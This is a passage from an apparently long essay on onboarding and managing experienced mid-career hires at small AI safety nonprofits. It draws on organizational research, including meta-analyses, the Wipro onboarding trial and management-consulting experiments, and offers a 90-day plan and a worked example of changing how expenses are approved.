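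Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, repeated the exercise with 183 samples and put more weight on colleagues. They compared seven possible influences at once, including personality, age and work experience. One standard deviation more mentoring and support from colleagues was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more acceptance, and with smaller gains in role clarity and task mastery. Of these three measures, only acceptance was linked to all five later outcomes: job satisfaction, commitment, plans to leave, well-being and performance as rated by others. For performance alone, task mastery had a slightly stronger link than acceptance (0.26 versus 0.21).

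Age and years of full-time work made no significant difference in that comparison. This is weaker evidence about experienced hires than it seems, because the average newcomer in these samples was 28 and very few samples can have averaged near 47. The support results are also correlations, and capable, likeable newcomers probably attract more help.

Neither meta-analysis tested whether the size of the organization matters, but the newer one helps small employers by reporting results for each element of structured onboarding. Training newcomers as a group, away from their work, had the weakest links with adjustment, including a correlation of 0.10 with task mastery. A clear order of steps and a timetable correlated at 0.43 with role clarity. Having experienced colleagues as role models and feeling valued by the organization as they were had the strongest links overall, with correlations from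 0.29 to 0.47.

A group of 15 can't run an induction class for one person, but judging by these figures, it doesn't lose much by going without one. It can easily write a timetable. A role model is harder to provide, because nobody in the group has ever been head of operations. The closest substitute would be someone who does the same job at another nonprofit.

*Building on the Past* (Beyer and Hannah, 2002) covers people much more like an experienced hire in AI safety. It draws on repeated interviews with two groups of experienced professionals during their first six months at a research organization. Those with varied careers generally adjusted better than those with narrow ones. They had more past roles to draw on when deciding how to behave, more know-how that matched some part of the new job, and more ways of coping with change. This was a small, detailed study of one employer, so it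 is more useful for suggesting explanations than for showing how common they are. Still, it gives the invented group a reason to be pleased that its head of operations once ran the office of a 20-person hospice, and to expect someone with 17 years in one large institution to need more help.

### An hour about the newcomer's strengths

Most onboarding tells newcomers about the organization. *Breaking Them In Or Eliciting Their Best* (Cable, Gino and Staats, 2013) tested the opposite approach at Wipro, an Indian company that runs call centers for other firms, by varying one hour of the first day for 605 new agents.

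In the personal version, a senior leader talked about how the job would let people be themselves. The 96 newcomers then worked alone on a survival puzzle, wrote about a time when they were at their best and how they could repeat it in this job, and used what they had written to introduce themselves to their group. They received sweatshirts with their own names. Another 101 people heard why Wipro was an outstanding company and received sweatshirts with its name. The remaining 408 had the usual orientation.

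After about seven months, the share of agents who had left was 47 percent higher with the usual orientation, and 27 percent higher with the company version, than with the personal version. On the one client account with data, customers were also more satisfied with agents who had the personal version than with those who had the usual orientation.

These effects are large for one hour, and they would probably be smaller elsewhere. Wipro's agents started in batches of 15 to 25, and the researchers assigned whole batches to each version, so the 96 people probably came from only four to six batches. One unusually good trainer could explain part of the difference.

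In May 2025, Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the researchers, and ended her employment after allegations of academic misconduct and fraud, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). On Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers, Cable and Staats stated that she did not collect the call center data. Cable wrote that they still have those data and have reproduced the results, but cannot publish the data because of a confidentiality agreement. Gino did lead the data collection for the paper's second study, a laboratory experiment with 175 students, and neither Cable nor Staats ever had the raw data, so it is safest to disregard that study.

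Call center agents mostly work alone, whereas people in a small research group depend on each other. Cable and colleagues thought the personal approach might therefore be more useful in close teams, but they weren't sure whether it would work better or worse for highly paid staff. An experienced hire would probably find the sweatshirt silly, but the questions still make sense for her. The group hired her for things she already does well, and without the questions, she and the director may spend the first week talking only about what she doesn't know.

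### Help from colleagues and peers

gergo proposed teaming experienced newcomers with younger people who know the field. He had in mind new projects that need funding, and he gave no measured results, but a similar pairing could work inside an organization. In the invented group, a researcher with three years in the field would be a better partner than the junior operations colleague, who reports to the newcomer and may hesitate to tell her that she has misunderstood something. Before a strategy meeting, the researcher could explain that two colleagues have disagreed about a project for a year, and that "maybe we should revisit this" means one of them wants to close it.

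Mentoring can go in both directions. The researcher may be about to supervise someone for the first time, and the head of operations has seen many people do that badly. A senior person may also find it easier to ask basic questions if she gives something in return. No one seems to have measured the results of two-way mentoring in AI safety. Bauer and colleagues found a stronger link between mentoring and role clarity in individualistic countries such as the United States (0.38) than in collectivist ones such as China (0.17), but they didn't compare younger mentors with older ones.

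An interviewee in *New talent is coming to AI safety* said that some employers in other industries assign each job applicant a buddy, who is not involved in the hiring decision and passes questions and feedback in both directions. Linnik and Ismaili weren't sure that AI safety organizations could manage this yet. Giving a new hire a buddy should be easier, because it takes only one willing colleague. The organization should count the time that colleague spends with the new hire as work, or the meetings will stop when a deadline approaches.

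Guided reading takes the fewest resources of any form of help. gergo says people can gain context quickly, but this is his impression from conversations, and he didn't test a reading plan. Long book lists suit job seekers better than someone who has a payroll to run. In her first month, the head of operations would learn more of what she needs from the group's last three grant applications, annotated by the researcher who wrote them.

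Introductions may matter more than reading. One person in Linnik and Ismaili's first study argued that senior outsiders mainly lack people to connect them to the field. gergo advises newcomers to arrive a week before a conference and work from a shared office used by people in the field. An employer can pay for that week and send introductions in advance. Neither suggestion comes with measured results. However, in the studies that Bauer and colleagues combined, newcomers who networked more adjusted somewhat better (correlations of 0.16 to 0.26).

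Some of those contacts should be about her age. Under Bar's post, Patrick Gruban wrote that people with families and busy jobs probably want to meet others at a similar point in life, and that EA may not be the best place to look. Karen Singleton recommended a program for mid-career and senior people run by the nonprofit High Impact Professionals, which she found thoughtful and welcoming to all ages. Both spoke from their own experience, and nobody has tested whether such contacts help people stay in a job. The ideal peer for the head of operations would be someone of 45 or 50 who runs operations at another small nonprofit and can tell her which of her problems are normal.

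### A senior outsider who learned in weeks

The most encouraging case from Linnik and Ismaili's interviews is a newcomer to AI safety who learned within weeks to handle an organization's relations with other institutions. The nature of the job may explain much of this speed, because someone who deals with ministries or large companies needs to know how such institutions make decisions, and a senior person from outside may know this better than anyone else on the staff. The newcomer had to learn enough about AI safety to describe the organization accurately, but could presumably pass technical questions to colleagues. The employer stressed gains in efficiency rather than new contacts, which suggests that the newcomer also improved how the organization worked internally.

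The story comes from an interview about which hires had done well, so it shows that learning in weeks is possible but doesn't show that it is typical. It includes no figures, and it doesn't specify how much help the newcomer had.

It is still a good argument for giving an experienced hire an early project that uses her existing skills. Several people in the field recommend short projects as a way in, though none has compared newcomers who had one with newcomers who didn't. The best first project also teaches her how the organization works. If the head of operations starts by producing proper monthly accounts, she will have to ask every team what it spent and why. By the end of the month, she will know what each team is working on and which grants pay for it, and the directors will have the accounts they needed. Redesigning the research strategy meetings would be a bad first project, because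 it requires context she doesn't have yet and makes little use of her accounting skills.

### A 90-day plan

The plan below is for the head of operations in a 40-hour week. The hours are estimates, and nobody has tested them.

| Hours per week | Week 1 | Weeks 2–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own work | 12 | 24 | 32 | 35 |
| Meeting staff and outside contacts | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
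| Reading, including past decisions | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| The researcher she is paired with | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Her director | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Peers at other organizations | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first week, she spends 45 minutes with each of the 13 staff other than her director and the paired researcher. This takes just under ten hours and leaves two hours for the board chair and the outside accountant. She can ask everyone what they are working on, what slows them down, and whom they would ask if they were stuck.

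Over 13 weeks, she spends 387 hours on her own work and 133 hours, about a quarter of her time, on everything else. The plan takes at most 83 hours from others in the group, including 18 each from the director and the researcher. Directors who accepted the 72 staff hours in the group's shortened hiring process can hardly object to spending slightly more time helping her succeed.

Her own work starts with the monthly accounts. In the second month, she runs the year's first hiring round, and in the third she works out the full cost of one research team's plans. She and the director should already have agreed who decides what. At each checkpoint, they set aside an hour and both answer a question.

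| Checkpoint | What should be true by then | She asks | He asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Her desk, laptop and accounts work, and he is there | "What should I leave alone for the first month?" | "When did you do your best work, and how could you do more of it here?" |
| Day 30 | The first monthly accounts are done, and she knows whom to ask about each grant | "Which of my questions surprised you?" | "How does the job differ from what we told you?" |
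| Day 60 | A hiring round is under way, and she can explain what each research team is for | "Where do you still check my work, and why?" | "What do you still have to find out by accident?" |
| Day 90 | Payroll, accounts and recruitment run without him, and she has costed one research plan | "What would you want me to do differently next quarter?" | "Knowing what you know now, would you take this job again?" |

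His question on day 30 deserves a careful answer. Bauer and colleagues found only a few studies on the subject, but in those, newcomers whose expectations the organization had met tended to be clearer about their role (a correlation of 0.40). If she expected to spend a third of her time on recruitment and it takes two thirds, they should change either the job or the description before she starts to feel misled.

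There is no evidence that learning stops at day 90, though it is a convenient date. Beyer and Hannah followed their professionals for twice that long. In the 2020 study of first-day conditions, early adjustment was somewhat related to managers' ratings at nine months, but much less to their ratings at twelve. A slow first month is therefore a poor reason to give up on someone.

The plan would have to change for other jobs. A policy lead might spend six hours a week on outside meetings throughout the first three months, and a remote employee would need a few days in the office during the first week. A new grantmaker might need most of that time for reading and conversations, and would be only partly ready at the end of the three months.

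### Slow learning, or something else?

If the accounts are late for the second time on day 60, the director may conclude that the new hire is slow, while she may conclude that he is impossible to work with. They should look for evidence before settling on an explanation, because what they should do depends on which one is right.

| Possible explanation | What would point to it | What to try |
|---|---|---|
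| She is still learning | Her mistakes change from month to month, and she rarely repeats one after someone explains it | Continue, and look again in four weeks |
| The role doesn't suit her | She does part of the job very well, but the group mostly needs the other part | Divide the work differently or pay a contractor for some of it |
| Her manager is causing the delay | Her work waits for his decisions, or his other reports have the same complaint | Let the other director manage her for a month |
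| Their values clash | She can explain the group's strategy fairly and still thinks it is wrong | Discuss honestly whether she can work toward it |

The accounts might be late because two research leads never send her their spending. If so, she may not have learned that they respond only to messages from the director, or the director may have failed to tell them that her deadlines matter. Asking her for a timeline of what she was waiting for, and from whom, would settle this faster than discussing her attitude.

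The director shouldn't be the only judge of whether he is the problem. The other director or an outside adviser can talk to him and the new hire, and should also ask whether anyone on the staff is making her work harder. Few studies have examined colleagues who undermine newcomers, but Bauer and colleagues found strong negative correlations between such behavior and newcomers' adjustment (−0.39 to −0.50). In a small group, a researcher who resents the new expense rules might tell everyone that the new hire doesn't understand the mission.

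A new hire who lacks context can also seem to disagree with the group's values, as in an interview. The researcher can ask her to explain why the group works on its chosen problem, as if to a skeptical friend. If the researcher doesn't recognize the group's reasoning in her answer, the new hire hasn't learned the strategy yet and can't really have rejected it. If her answer is accurate and she thinks the strategy is a waste of money, the disagreement is real, which matters for a head of operations but may not matter much for a bookkeeper.

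Employers should judge whether a new hire fits in separately from how well she does the job. In the 2025 meta-analysis, newcomers who felt that they fitted in were more satisfied and less likely to leave, but the link between fit and performance wasn't statistically significant. An experienced hire who eats lunch alone and produces excellent accounts may be lonely, and the organization should worry about losing her, but it has no reason to mark down her work.

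### Parting well

Sometimes the new hire should leave. gergo writes that organizations try hard to avoid firing people, partly because funders may take a firing or an unhappy employee as a sign of poor management. A director with this in mind may let a bad match continue for a year, which is unfair to someone who gave up a senior career and could be looking for another job. It is better for the two of them to agree at day 60 on what has to change, and to decide whether the hire will stay at day 90 or on a later date that both have written down. Either of them can decide to end the job.

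Before ending anyone's employment, the group should talk to an employment lawyer, because notice periods and protection against dismissal vary by country. It should then tell the person the real reason in terms of the work. "We need someone to spend most of the week on recruitment, and you've told us you dislike it" is something they can use in their next job search. A 47-year-old who hears that she "wasn't a culture fit" in an office full of people in their twenties may reasonably suspect that it means her age. If part of the job went well, the group could offer the person a paid contract for that part, but only if it needs the work done.

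A generous notice period is worth paying for, since hiring in the field is slow and she may have no old job to return to. She and the director should agree in writing on what to tell the staff, because people at other organizations will hear about it. He should also give her a written reference before asking what the group did wrong. A departing employee has even more reason than a rejected candidate to hold back criticism, so the outside adviser can ask her instead and pass on the main points.

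In her last two weeks, she should add her own decisions to the history she received when she started, with her reasons and the names of the people she dealt with. If she is willing, she can leave a phone number so that her successor can get answers with one call.

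## Introducing working methods from other sectors

By her fourth month, the new head of operations can run payroll and close the accounts without help. She has probably also listed things she would do differently, and others in the field would recognize many of them. One interviewee told Linnik and Ismaili that documented procedures, knowledge management, ways to measure progress and offboarding were missing. Two interviewees thought organizations were starting to move from just getting by to deliberately building such systems.

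Another interviewee had tried to encourage this by running informal training sessions on how other sectors work. The sessions covered managing people, writing standard procedures and tracking the organization's health, for example by counting resignations or checking how many staff met their manager that month. They caused a lot of friction, though the interviewee thought they could be very valuable. This is only the trainer's account, so it is unclear whether colleagues were stubborn or the sessions taught some of the wrong things.

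Doing without outside methods also causes problems. One organization had to correct the work of operations staff who made decisions as researchers would. A researcher may treat each problem as new and look for the best answer to it. This works well in research, but payroll should be done the same way every month.

### Does imported management practice help?

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in 17 cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013). Consultants spent a month examining plants in all the firms and gave each plant recommendations. In 11 randomly chosen firms, they stayed four more months, free of charge, to help put the recommendations into practice. They promoted 38 practices, such as recording defects by type and servicing machines before they broke down. Within a year, productivity in the plants that received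 the extra help had risen by 17 percent compared with the others.

The share of practices in use rose by 38 percentage points in the plants with hands-on help, but by only 12 points in the plants that received recommendations alone. The commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* who described how financial firms treat wrong hires also recommended auditable hiring, performance management and clearly defined values, and called these "pretty easy changes to make". However, the Indian firms needed months of help with simpler changes.

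J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* suggests that the firms hadn't adopted the practices earlier because they had often never heard of the less common ones and didn't believe the common ones would raise profits. An experienced hire can quickly explain an unfamiliar practice, but people who doubt that a practice works will want to see results. The consultants met the same doubts, and they often began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory and moved on to harder ones after the directors had seen improvements.

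Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms in 2017 for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018). The plants that had received hands-on help had lost 40 percent of their original gain in management practices, and the plants that had received only recommendations had lost two thirds of their smaller gain. Firms often abandoned written procedures displayed on the factory floor and several routines that needed daily attention from managers. They kept recording defects by type, clearing out old stock and maintaining machines, all of which had brought quick benefits. In the plants with hands-on help, the arrival of a new plant manager accounted for more than half of the abandoned practices. Others lapsed because directors became busy elsewhere or the firm decided they weren't worth the effort.

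The textile firms averaged about 270 employees and could count defects in their cloth and measure profits. A research nonprofit has no similar product to inspect, and its most important results may take years to appear. Bloom and colleagues also cite two studies in which smaller firms received lighter consulting and gradually dropped the new practices over three years. A group of 15 could expect a result closer to this from an occasional adviser, which is a reason to have someone on staff who can make changes and maintain them.

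One experiment studied start-ups, which are closer in size to young AI safety organizations. In *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?*, Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues (2018) randomly paired 100 founders of Indian technology companies at a three-day retreat, where they advised each other on management and growth. Some founders met their staff, set goals and gave feedback about once a week, others about once a month. Two years later, companies whose founder had been paired with someone who did this weekly rather than monthly had 28 percent more employees, or about 2.5 people at the median company, and were 10 percentage points more likely to have survived.

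Founders who had an MBA or had attended a start-up training program responded little to their partner's advice. A 27-year-old director who came up through a research fellowship has neither, so he may benefit from such advice. But every founder in the experiment got a partner, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from good advice helping and how much from bad advice hurting. Chatterji and colleagues also note earlier research suggesting that frequent monitoring can harm knowledge-intensive work.

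The evidence closest to research work comes from British universities. VoxEU's *Management and university performance* summarizes interviews with about 250 heads of department in business, computer science, psychology and English. Better-managed departments did better in research and student satisfaction, even after adjusting for university type, resources and past performance. Most of the link came from how departments recruited, kept and promoted people. Targets and monitoring mattered much less, and the quality of the university's central personnel office added nothing.

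These are correlations, and success may make it easier for a department to attract good people. Still, the correlations suggest that the head of operations would do more good by improving how the group recruits and promotes researchers than by asking researchers for weekly figures.

### Systems and outside managers in young companies

In *Building Sustainable High-Growth Startup Companies*, Antonio Davila, George Foster and Ning Jia examine when 78 young Californian companies adopted structured management systems. Castillo (2011) reports that companies with such systems in their early years grew three times faster than their competitors. One manager in the study explained the limits of running a company informally: "We figure our personalities can go through one floor and two walls." The article puts the difficult transition at 50 to 100 employees. The AI safety employers that BlueDot interviewed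 have fewer than 50, so most of the field hasn't reached that point.

Some systems seem useful much earlier. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Smart Startups Don't Wait to Set Up Accounting Systems* (2005), companies that quickly introduced operating budgets, cash budgets and financial monitoring grew faster in revenue and staff. Part of the reason is that growth leads companies to adopt systems. *Management Control Systems in Early-Stage Startup Companies* (Davila and Foster, 2007) found that companies with more employees adopted systems faster and that adoption in turn affected size. A group of 15 therefore has good reason to keep a cash forecast but can probably wait to write a personnel manual.

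Start-ups also import working methods by hiring a chief executive from outside. *Venture Capital and the Professionalization of Start-Up Firms* (Hellmann and Puri, 2002) found that Silicon Valley companies with venture capital were more likely to replace the founder with an outside chief executive, and did so sooner. They also tended to have more professional personnel policies. The findings don't show whether the companies benefited from these changes.

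*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, by Ewens and Marx, finds that replacing founders improved performance. In simple comparisons, startups that replace a founder perform worse, but this may be because investors mostly replace founders whose companies are already in trouble. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes to 14 US states' laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict executives from joining rivals. These changes affected how many outside executives were available, regardless of how any particular company was doing.

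An operations hire at a nonprofit reports to the founder instead of replacing him, and no investor is pressing the founder to listen to her. Growth is also a weaker sign of success at a nonprofit. Revenue growth shows that a company has found customers who want its product, but a nonprofit can triple its budget by persuading one funder, without reducing any risk from AI.

### Good reasons to resist

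Colleagues who object to a new procedure are sometimes right, because a newcomer sees the drawbacks of an existing practice without seeing the problem it prevents. For example, the group's equal pay for researchers at the same level looks odd to someone from a hospital, but it ended a dispute that had nearly led two people to leave.

Small demands on everyone's time also add up. A form that takes each of 15 people ten minutes a week uses 130 hours a year, more than three working weeks. The person who introduces the form gets tidier records, while everyone else does most of the work.

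Some methods depend on the size of the institution they come from. In a large charity, one person can order equipment, another can approve the order and a third can pay for it, which makes theft harder and mistakes less likely. A group of 12 may have only two people in operations. If it copies this arrangement exactly, either purchases stop whenever one of them is on vacation or a researcher ends up signing forms without reading them. The group could get much of the protection by having a director look through the bank statement each month.

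A technology professional told Linnik and Ismaili that the best hiring processes at big companies made an immediate offer to the first candidate who met every criterion. This practice suits a company hiring hundreds of engineers better than a small group filling its only senior operations post.

The habits of research and development teams in established industries may suit AI safety organizations better than those of a hospital or a bank, because these teams also have to manage people whose results are hard to predict. One commenter on Linnik and Ismaili's first article complained that AI safety organizations made no visible effort to learn from such teams.

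People also defend a practice because they are used to it or because it gives them control. It helps to ask what problem the practice solves and when that problem last came up. If nobody can answer, the case for a trial is fairly strong.

### Replacing ad hoc expense approval

A sensible sequence is to learn why the present practice exists, pick one serious problem, agree on a measure, run a short trial, and keep the change or drop it. Nobody appears to have tested this sequence in AI safety organizations, though it resembles how the consultants persuaded the Indian directors. The figures in the next example are invented.

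In the research group, anyone who wants to buy something still messages whichever director is online, even though the head of operations has had authority over spending up to $10,000 since she started. She asks the longest-serving researcher how the habit began and learns that three years ago, someone rented computing power at $50 an hour and left it running over a four-day weekend, which cost $4,800. The directors then asked to see every purchase.

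She had planned to let staff spend up to $200 without asking. That rule would have allowed the computing, because the first hour cost only $50, so it also has to cover any purchase that keeps adding charges.

Next she checks whether expenses are the right place to start. She times 20 requests and finds that staff spend about ten minutes on each, including reminders, and directors spend six. With 60 requests a month, that comes to 16 hours. She spends another eight hours a month working out which grant should pay for what. The other problem on her list, a messy contracts folder, wastes about two hours a month, so it can wait.

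She and her director agree on the test before the trial starts, because afterward each could pick a number that supports their own view. They will keep the new rule if it saves at least eight hours a month and spending on small purchases rises by no more than $500 a month. The trial lasts two months, and the old practice returns unless they both decide otherwise.

The trial rule lets staff buy anything under $200 if they record the receipt and the grant within a week. She answers larger requests within one working day. Subscriptions and rented computing need her approval and a spending cap, even if they cost little at first. For comparison, she also estimates what her old charity's process, a form and three signatures, would require.

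| Hours per month | Present practice | Charity's procedure, estimated | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff making requests or recording purchases | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| Approving | 6 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Matching purchases to grants | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Director's monthly check | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 24 | 36 | 12 |

The charity's procedure would have produced better records than the present practice but taken 50% more time. The trial rule halves the time. Under it, staff make six more small purchases a month, which cost $360 in total. The 12 hours saved each month are worth $1,080 at about $90 an hour, roughly the cost of a researcher's time, so the group gains $720 a month even if it needed none of the extra purchases. Designing and explaining the rule took about 14 hours, which the group recovers in a little over a month.

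Both conditions are met, so they keep the rule. But the trial provides little evidence about the spending cap, because a mistake that happened once in three years probably won't recur within two months. For rare, expensive problems, the group has to rely on reasoning and on what has happened at similar organizations.

If the rule had saved only three hours, she should have dropped it and told everyone why. Colleagues who saw her drop one of her own ideas would probably be more willing to try the next one.

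To make the change last, she should plan for what undid the improvements in India. The junior colleague can run the system from the start, so it doesn't depend on her staying. The group should include the $4,800 weekend in its history of decisions, or a future head of operations may remove the cap as pointless bureaucracy.

Other gaps are harder to measure, but a measure closely tied to the problem usually works better than a general score. For offboarding, the group could count how often a successor has to call the person who left. For people management, a director and a researcher could separately write down the researcher's top priority for the month and see whether their answers match.

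### How the attempt fails

The same proposal could easily have gone badly if, in her third week, she had told a staff meeting that every serious charity requires three signatures. The same kind of appeal to authority went wrong in the dispute over reserves. Some of her colleagues would have kept messaging the directors, who would have kept answering.

An experienced hire is more persuasive when she describes a case from her previous job and then asks a question. She might say, "At the charity, one person both placed orders and paid for them, and we lost $30,000 before anyone noticed. Does one person do both here?" Her colleagues can check. If two people already split those tasks, she can move on.

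An example from a similar organization may be more persuasive than one from a hospital. After 2011, the Indian firms that had received only recommendations added few new practices, and they copied most of those from other firms in their industry. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* mentioned a group for operations staff at EA organizations and asked whether there was a similar one for personnel work. Linnik and Ismaili didn't know of one in AI safety.

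Organizations can also hire someone for her experience and then prevent her from using it. The directors may answer each proposal with "you don't have the context yet", which is often true in her first month but much less convincing by her ninth. They may require everyone's agreement before any trial, so that one reluctant researcher can stop it. Or they may approve a new expense rule but keep answering requests in the chat, which ends the trial without a decision.

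The directors can reduce this risk before she joins by naming one practice they want changed and one they intend to keep. After six months, they should count how many of her proposals they have tried. If she has made five and they have tried none, they should work out whether the proposals were poor or the directors never wanted the changes they hired her to make. If one director is blocking her proposals, she can use the escalation steps they agreed on before she started.
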